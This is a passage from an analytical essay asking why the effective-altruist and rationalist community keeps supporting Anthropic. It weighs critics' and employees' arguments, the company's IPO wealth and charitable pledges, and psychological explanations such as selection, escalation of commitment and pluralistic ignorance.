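The other limit was a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research on making future models more capable. Olle Häggström, a Swedish statistician who writes about AI risk, was scathing about this in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumed that six more generations of Claude would take the world past the point of no return, so six 14-day waits would postpone disaster by 84 days.

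Amodei wanted a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, for which the same calculation gives 12 to 18 months. Häggström objected that Amodei would not do this unless his competitors had to as well. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h near a cliff in thick fog, and he now revised the 50 to 85. His arithmetic is reasonable for the 14-day rule, but his post does not mention the six-week delay that Amodei announced in the same essay.

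Häggström was taking sides in a wider argument about whether labs should stop without waiting for others. Scott Alexander, one of the most widely read rationalist writers, had argued against this idea in *Against SURA*, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Mowshowitz's critical summary in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause is the best plan but expects it to fail, in which case the world's chances depend on having AI companies whose staff take alignment seriously. He thinks persuading those companies to stop and those employees to quit would undermine that fallback to improve the odds of a plan that probably won't happen.

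Mowshowitz thought Alexander's strongest point was that people should work for a pause while also preparing for its failure. He rejected the argument that doing something evil is fine because somebody else would do it anyway, and thought that people who quit loudly obviously help raise the alarm. Alexander thought that, without a global pause, a well-run effort by a country with a lead had at least a 90% chance of working, but Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months.

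Here, well-known members of the community argued about the inevitability premise itself and gave probabilities, unlike the tame dissent that President Johnson tolerated. But the argument came five years after the first investors had to decide whether another lab was a good idea.

### A former employee's letter

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic around the end of August 2026 after almost two years there, first doing research and then leading an infrastructure team. In a letter he published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, he wrote that he was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

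He said the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. He joined only in October 2024, so he did not witness the early stages, but his summary fits what Amodei and others said publicly at the time.

Zarkesh does not think anyone was insincere. If employees believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify compromises on safety. He was disturbed by how strong a case anyone needed for a decision that might cause the company to fall behind. He also thought Anthropic had an incentive to think poorly of its competitors, especially OpenAI and Sam Altman, because the more charitably its employees judged those rivals, the harder it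 became to defend their own part in speeding up the race.

Zarkesh described the same pressure on individuals. He said that people who see themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may do harm, and that biases are hard to notice when everyone around them shares them. Even when he had doubts, he did not see how much of his own reasoning was motivated until he left.

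Zarkesh's account comes closer than any other public account to describing collective rationalization from inside Anthropic, and it is more specific than most outside criticism because he names the belief that the reasoning protected. It is limited as evidence because he was describing his own mind in retrospect, after hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, who have biases of their own. He gave no example of a colleague dismissing a particular warning, and he cannot know how many of the people who stayed had considered the same doubts and rejected them for good reasons.

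He did not conclude that Anthropic should close. He credited it with real sacrifices, including the training delay, and thought it was in an extraordinary position to influence the industry if it questioned some of the beliefs that had got it there.

### What changed in practice

The responses can be sorted by how much each person gave up.

| Response | Person | What they gave up or conceded | What they kept |
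|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | Zarkesh | His job and his belief that the company does more good than harm | Hope that it can steer the industry |
| Abandoned | Coxon | His job, his unvested shares and his career in the industry | Optimism that labs can coordinate |
| Qualified | Karnofsky | Confidence in strict commitments | The case for not slowing down alone |
| Qualified | Hubinger | Any claim that Anthropic has a plan for superintelligence | His job and his trust in the company's intentions |
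| Qualified | Amodei | His objection to slowing the industry | The founding strategy and his opposition to a pause |
| Reaffirmed | Tallinn | Certainty about whether the overall effect was good | His reasons for investing |
| Reaffirmed | Alexander | Nothing, since he already preferred a global pause | The case against a lab stopping alone |

Everyone in the qualified group works for Anthropic. They have changed their views about promises, plans and pace, but still think the company should be at the frontier. The people who gave up that view left Anthropic before saying so publicly.

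Career advisers and funders seem to have changed little. 80,000 Hours does not seem to have announced any change in its advice after the RSP revision or Coxon's resignation. Robert Wiblin interviewed Karnofsky at length for its podcast after Karnofsky had moved to Anthropic, and Karnofsky said that people with almost any skills could now find useful work on AI safety. The interview suggests that 80,000 Hours still considered Anthropic's staff worth listening to, though inviting a guest does not amount to recommending his employer.

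Tallinn, an early investor, defended his decision in 2025. Samin reported that Nishad Singh, like Moskovitz, had come away from Anthropic believing it would not push the frontier, and that some people who heard this promise now think Amodei broke his word. He did not name them. No early investor seems to have sold a stake and publicly cited Anthropic's conduct as the reason. The share listing in November will make such decisions easier to observe, but companies usually bar insiders from selling for some months after a listing, so it had revealed little by early December.

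Hardly anyone had said in advance what would change their mind. The early employee who wrote down conditions for leaving listed a severe or wilful violation of the RSP among them. The February revision did not trigger that condition, because rewriting a policy does not violate it. Karnofsky said a future pause would depend on the evidence and the politics at the time. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", but gave no test an outsider could apply. Samin had asked staff to register in advance what evidence would make them leave, and if any registered it, they kept it private.

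Public statements give a skewed picture of whether supporters have reconsidered. People who resign have reason to explain themselves, and journalists have reason to quote them. Employees who weighed the same arguments and stayed mostly say nothing, perhaps because they are satisfied or because speaking would be awkward. Zarkesh himself observed that few people leave Anthropic. Supporters outside the company who quietly stopped recommending it would also leave no public record.

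Many of the loudest critics were never supporters, so their continued opposition does not show that the company lost anyone. Yudkowsky never had faith in the RSP, and Häggström was unimpressed before the 14-day rule existed. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at Yudkowsky's institute, thinks effective altruism's net effect on AI risk was probably positive, but he is very unsure and counts its entanglement with Anthropic among the bad parts. Some opponents have also stopped looking for arguments that might change anyone's mind, including their own. When someone on LessWrong suggested finding the points the disagreement depended on, one critic replied that persuading Anthropic's staff was not their job, since the staff's financial incentives made them the hardest people to convince.

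## What else could explain the community's support?

The critic who thought Anthropic's staff were too well paid to be persuaded was blaming money rather than groupthink. Money could keep thousands of people loyal even if they never discussed the company's strategy with each other. Other explanations would also lead outsiders to see many intelligent people still supporting Anthropic despite critics' warnings. Several could be true at once, even of the same person, so it helps to know what we would expect to see under each one but not the others.

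| Explanation | Distinguishing prediction |
|---|---|
| Reasonable judgement | Supporters change their conclusions when a premise fails, even if this costs them something |
| Individual interest | Support is strongest among people with the most shares, and weakens once they have sold |
| Selection | Insiders already approve of the company when they join, while equally well-informed people who stayed out do not |
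| Escalation of commitment | After bad news, the people who made the original decision defend it more strongly than newcomers do |
| Private doubt | People admit doubts in a confidential survey that they hide from colleagues |
| Collective rationalization | The same unexamined replies turn up even among people with no shares and no past decision to defend |

### A reasonable judgement

Some supporters believe a pause in AI development was never attainable. If they are right, other companies were going to build powerful AI anyway, and a more careful competitor was the best option left.

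Two participants in a LessWrong discussion estimated how likely Anthropic would have been to reach a meaningful agreement with OpenAI and Google if it had really tried. One guessed 10%, thought that was high enough to justify trying, and suggested hiring top negotiators to work on nothing else. The other guessed 1–2%, citing commercial pressure, antitrust law and the difficulty of bringing in companies such as Meta, DeepSeek and xAI.

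Even the lower guess, a 2% chance of getting an agreement, doesn't justify failing to seek one, though it is a good reason not to rely on one. If an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, a 2% chance of getting it would be worth 0.2 points, and a few negotiators would cost Anthropic almost nothing. In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Kaplan said that Anthropic had hoped its scaling policy might lead to a treaty or legislation, but that this "hasn't materialized as of yet". Setting an example with that policy and hoping others would follow is much less than negotiating with them.

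There is some evidence that supporters changed their minds when a premise failed. In 2026, Amodei came to support a coordinated slowdown. Transformer reported that when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Karnofsky said the old commitments had created pressure to understate the models' abilities in internal risk assessments. That is embarrassing to admit, and people who were only protecting their good opinion of the company would probably have kept it to themselves.

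But people can have a good argument for what they do and still do it for other reasons. Another LessWrong participant described employees who stay because they think a catastrophe is less likely if Anthropic rather than a rival builds powerful AI. The participant thought some of the most influential staff reasoned this way, but not most.

### Salaries, shares and fortunes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the company sold them at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion. Its employees held about 1.8 billion stock options, which let them buy shares at an average of $2.91. Options granted before 2024 let them buy at an average of 52 cents, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, so at the offer price those shares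 were worth about 160 times as much.

Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees held more than $1 million in equity and that about 600 held more than $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, thought that only about 2,800 current and former employees might have $1 million in shares they already owned outright. Both estimates come from models, because the company does not disclose individual holdings. Within days the share price had fallen below $83, according to Dagens PS's Swedish report *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, so nobody knows how much of this money people will receive.

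If money explains the support, people with more to lose should be more supportive. Coxon was a weak exception. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he had worked there for only four months and still held shares in OpenAI. Longer-serving employees who resign keep their vested shares, so money gives them more reason to avoid saying anything that might lower the share price than to stay.

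A better objection comes from Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. Fortune reported that he replied to Coxon, in a personal capacity, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" about human extinction. Senior staff usually hold more shares, so if money were distorting their view of the danger, we would expect them to worry less. But people can worry about AI without doubting Anthropic. Someone who expects catastrophe if a careless company builds powerful AI first has more reason to stay at a company they consider careful.

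Financial interest also doesn't easily explain support from people who have no shares, including many forum writers, or from those who backed the company before anyone knew what it would be worth. It better explains why support might harden from now on.

Employees who plan to give their money away have an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to succeed. This makes their conflict of interest harder to notice, because people find it easier to distrust their selfish motives than their charitable ones. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff have pledged to charity, and one for newer staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. With the three-for-one match, a gift worth $1 million becomes $4 million. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, whose stake can grow if the company's value rises far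 enough. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, although the pledges are not binding.

Some of the money Anthropic's employees give away will probably go to organisations that are supposed to scrutinise the company. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggested that groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible might receive a great deal, while PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which want development to stop, probably would not. Karnofsky himself had observed that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for potential outside reviewers.

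Nonprofits differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their employees. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which shows how few sources of money this field has. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson cited by KSL, but the nonprofit's budget may still depend on the share price.

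Timing limits how much the new fortunes can explain. Most of this money did not exist when the community formed its opinion, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Expecting money can also influence people, but a clearer test will come once staff have sold. If many former defenders then become critics, financial interest will have mattered more than it now appears.

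### Who joins and who leaves

Hiring and departures can leave a company's staff largely in agreement even if no one changes their mind. Suppose 300 of 1,000 qualified people think Anthropic does more good than harm, and 80% of them would take a job there, compared with 10% of the other 700. The company could then hire 240 supporters and 70 doubters. If 10% of the supporters and 30% of the doubters leave each year, supporters make up 85% of those who remain after two years, compared with 30% of the original 1,000. These numbers are invented to illustrate the effect.

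Employees may all give critics similar answers because the company hired people who already found those answers convincing. Each person may have considered the warnings carefully and reached an honest conclusion. To distinguish this from collective rationalization, we would need to know what employees believed before they joined.

Selection is especially important because Anthropic has grown so much. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four-fifths of them joined after it released Claude 3 and was clearly competing at the frontier. These people never had to decide whether Anthropic should exist. Their confidence is evidence of what kind of person accepts a job there, but it is poor evidence that the community reconsidered the founding.

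Departures are also ambiguous. VKTR reported that Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher at Anthropic, left in early 2026 to lead OpenAI's work on preparing for dangerous capabilities. He wrote of possible "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI, but his move to a rival frontier lab gives little reason to think he objected to frontier labs. Counting everyone who leaves would therefore overstate the number of doubters, and counting only those who publish a letter would understate it.

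Selection affects the wider community too. One long-time reader of the Effective Altruism Forum said that posts raising concerns about the movement's relationship with money appeared about once a month, usually got 20 to 50 upvotes and almost never got a reply from anyone powerful. The reader planned to leave as soon as another community offered comparable intellectual rigour. If many such people have left, the remaining community will agree more than it used to. Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who left, or those who turned down jobs at Anthropic.

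### Escalation of commitment

People sometimes put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and the classic experiment is in Barry Staw's 1976 paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*.

Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial vice-president of a company whose earnings were falling. Half of them chose which of two divisions should get $10 million in extra research money. The other half learned that an earlier executive had already chosen. All of them then saw five more years of results, in which the chosen division either recovered or went on declining. Finally they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

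Students who had chosen a division and seen it fail gave it about $13.1 million on average, nearly two-thirds of the money. Those whose choice had succeeded gave it about $9.2 million. Students who had inherited the decision gave the division about $9.4 million if it had failed and $8.4 million if it had succeeded. Failure therefore made a difference mainly when the student had made the original choice, and Staw concluded that people were trying to justify themselves.

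The students decided alone, so escalation doesn't require a group. If escalation explains the support, we would expect Anthropic's founders, early investors and early advisers to defend the company more strongly after bad news than the thousands of employees who joined later. Those employees resemble Staw's students who inherited a decision.

Nobody has made that comparison, and the public record is mixed. Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest, helped invent scaling policies, and now works for Anthropic, which is a pattern of growing commitment. But he also admitted that some of the language he helped write was a mistake. Tallinn, who led the first investment round, defends his decision but doesn't claim to know that its overall effect was good.

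Staw's experiment also differs from Anthropic's case because his students were giving money to a division with bad results, whereas Anthropic's backers could have left with a large profit. The bad news in Anthropic's case concerned the safety of the world, which annual accounts don't measure. Escalation could still explain why someone who had recommended the company would play down a warning, but not why most of today's staff joined.

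### Doubts kept quiet

In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a view but each believes that the others accept it. In a 1993 paper, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller gave the example of Princeton students who said they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student was. Anthropic employees might similarly keep quiet about their doubts because their colleagues seem confident, without knowing that those colleagues are hiding doubts too.

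Silence among doubters resembles two of Janis's other symptoms, self-censorship and the illusion of unanimity, but it differs from collective rationalization because the doubters haven't talked themselves out of their doubts. It is also more fragile, because once a few people speak up, others learn that they aren't alone, and opinion can seem to change suddenly.

When Hubinger and Marks spoke up within a day of Coxon's resignation, they confirmed that people at Anthropic fear AI, which Amodei and others had said for years. Their quick response is therefore weak evidence of that kind of collapse. *Anthropic: The 'responsible' AI company?*, The Week's digest of other outlets' reporting, says employees worry openly about mass unemployment and about AI systems that improve themselves. A former employee says that many colleagues nevertheless think it responsible for the company to acquire more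 power. If this is accurate, employees are open about both their anxiety and their confidence in Anthropic. The explanation would require hidden doubt about the company's role, but no current or former employee seems to have described keeping such doubts quiet because everyone else looked sure.

There is first-hand evidence of another reason for silence, which is that Anthropic had secret agreements with some people not to criticise it. Nanda, who left in mid-2022 after six months, received a cash payment for signing one. He had no equity for the company to threaten, and he described nothing improper in how it got his signature. He later thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak, and Anthropic released him when he asked. He did not say that he had been holding back criticism of its strategy, but agreements like his mean that the silence of some early leavers is weak evidence that they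 approved.

An anonymous survey could settle much of this by asking employees whether Anthropic does more good than harm and how they think their colleagues would answer. A large gap between employees' own views and their guesses about colleagues would be evidence of pluralistic ignorance.

### The same questions for the critics

Critics have a conclusion to protect as well, so it is fair to ask what would change their minds. One gave an unusually good answer. In early 2026 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum worried that employees' donations would weaken the organisations overseeing AI companies, and listed what we should see within five years if this was right:

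- Money from Anthropic shares makes up more than 40% of the funding of AI safety nonprofits.
- Organisations that recommend binding limits on AI development grow more slowly than the rest.
- METR's budget grows more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial funding outside the industry.

The writer promised to concede if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the organisations' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic. Few of the company's supporters have made such a specific commitment. The METR prediction is the weakest, because METR turns down some of this money on principle and might grow slowly for that reason alone. The predictions are also about funding, so they don't settle whether Anthropic should have been founded.

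Other critics say that no evidence of this kind would matter, because nobody should race to build something that may cause extinction. In one LessWrong argument, a critic compared doing so to killing one person to stop an assassin from killing two. Because this is a moral rule, forecasts can't refute it, and that is not a flaw. But the same critic also predicted, without offering evidence, that if Anthropic shut down over the risk of extinction, the shock would have "massive positive effects".

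Critics also have to account for the sacrifices Anthropic has made for safety. When Amodei listed them in reply to Calvin, he pointed out that someone could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz, a frequent harsh critic of the company, did not think any were "nefarious schemes". He shows that a person can object to Anthropic's strategy without explaining away its good conduct.

Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is sometimes reasonable. For example, it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which also hold back its Chinese competitors. A selfish motive is much harder to find for filters that annoy biologists and give rivals a selling point. Samin argues that Anthropic behaves well to impress its own employees, which would also explain the filters. As it stands, his explanation is as hard to refute as "others would build it anyway", but he could make it testable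 by predicting that Anthropic will make a serious sacrifice only after its staff have objected.

Interests can distort criticism too. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. She may be right, but grant-makers reject applicants for many reasons, and a rejected applicant is badly placed to know which one applied. Critics can also be attached to past decisions. Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic's first round, and it would be uncomfortable for him to conclude now that the company had made the world safer. He seems to have been alert to this sort of problem, since he declined partly to keep a financial interest from affecting his judgement.

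### Why the counterfactual invites both honesty and excuses

Supporters and critics disagree about what would have happened if Anthropic had never been founded, which no one can observe. Such counterfactuals are hard to judge even for people assessing their own careers. One machine-learning expert, who had given up capabilities research about ten years earlier, wrote on LessWrong that it was really hard to estimate what difference this had made. The expert had come up with several good ideas years early, but might have executed them badly. But just asking good questions over lunch at OpenAI might have made the company 2% faster.

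Estimates for whole companies vary even more. Another participant thought that if Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all stopped, powerful AI might arrive five to ten years later, because nobody else was pursuing it as effectively. Others expected little delay because the remaining developers would carry on. People have to choose an estimate from this range, and they can believe it sincerely because nothing they observe contradicts it.

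Because the counterfactual can't be checked, it also leaves room for motivated reasoning. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people who want to reach a certain conclusion still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and reach it only if they can. Without a checkable answer to restrain them, supporters can take the lowest plausible estimate of how much Anthropic speeds up the race, critics can take the highest, and both can defend their choice.

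New evidence seldom forces supporters or critics of Anthropic to change their minds. If OpenAI adopts a better safety practice, a supporter can credit Anthropic's example and a critic can credit governments. If OpenAI behaves worse, the supporter can say the world needs a careful lab even more, and the critic can say competition from Anthropic caused it. Any of these replies might be correct, but they become suspicious when the same person uses whichever one is convenient and never says beforehand what would show their view to be wrong.

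The critic with the moral rule answered this difficulty by arguing that people are bad at calculating the consequences of their actions, so they do better by refusing to cross certain lines, even when the calculation seems to favour crossing. An opponent replied that such rules work because nearly everyone keeps them, whereas other labs would carry on if Anthropic stopped. The opponent compared this to one country giving up its nuclear weapons alone. A rule removes the temptation to adjust the estimates, but people still have to choose the rule, and "never leave a dangerous technology to careless people" can sound as principled as "never help to build one".
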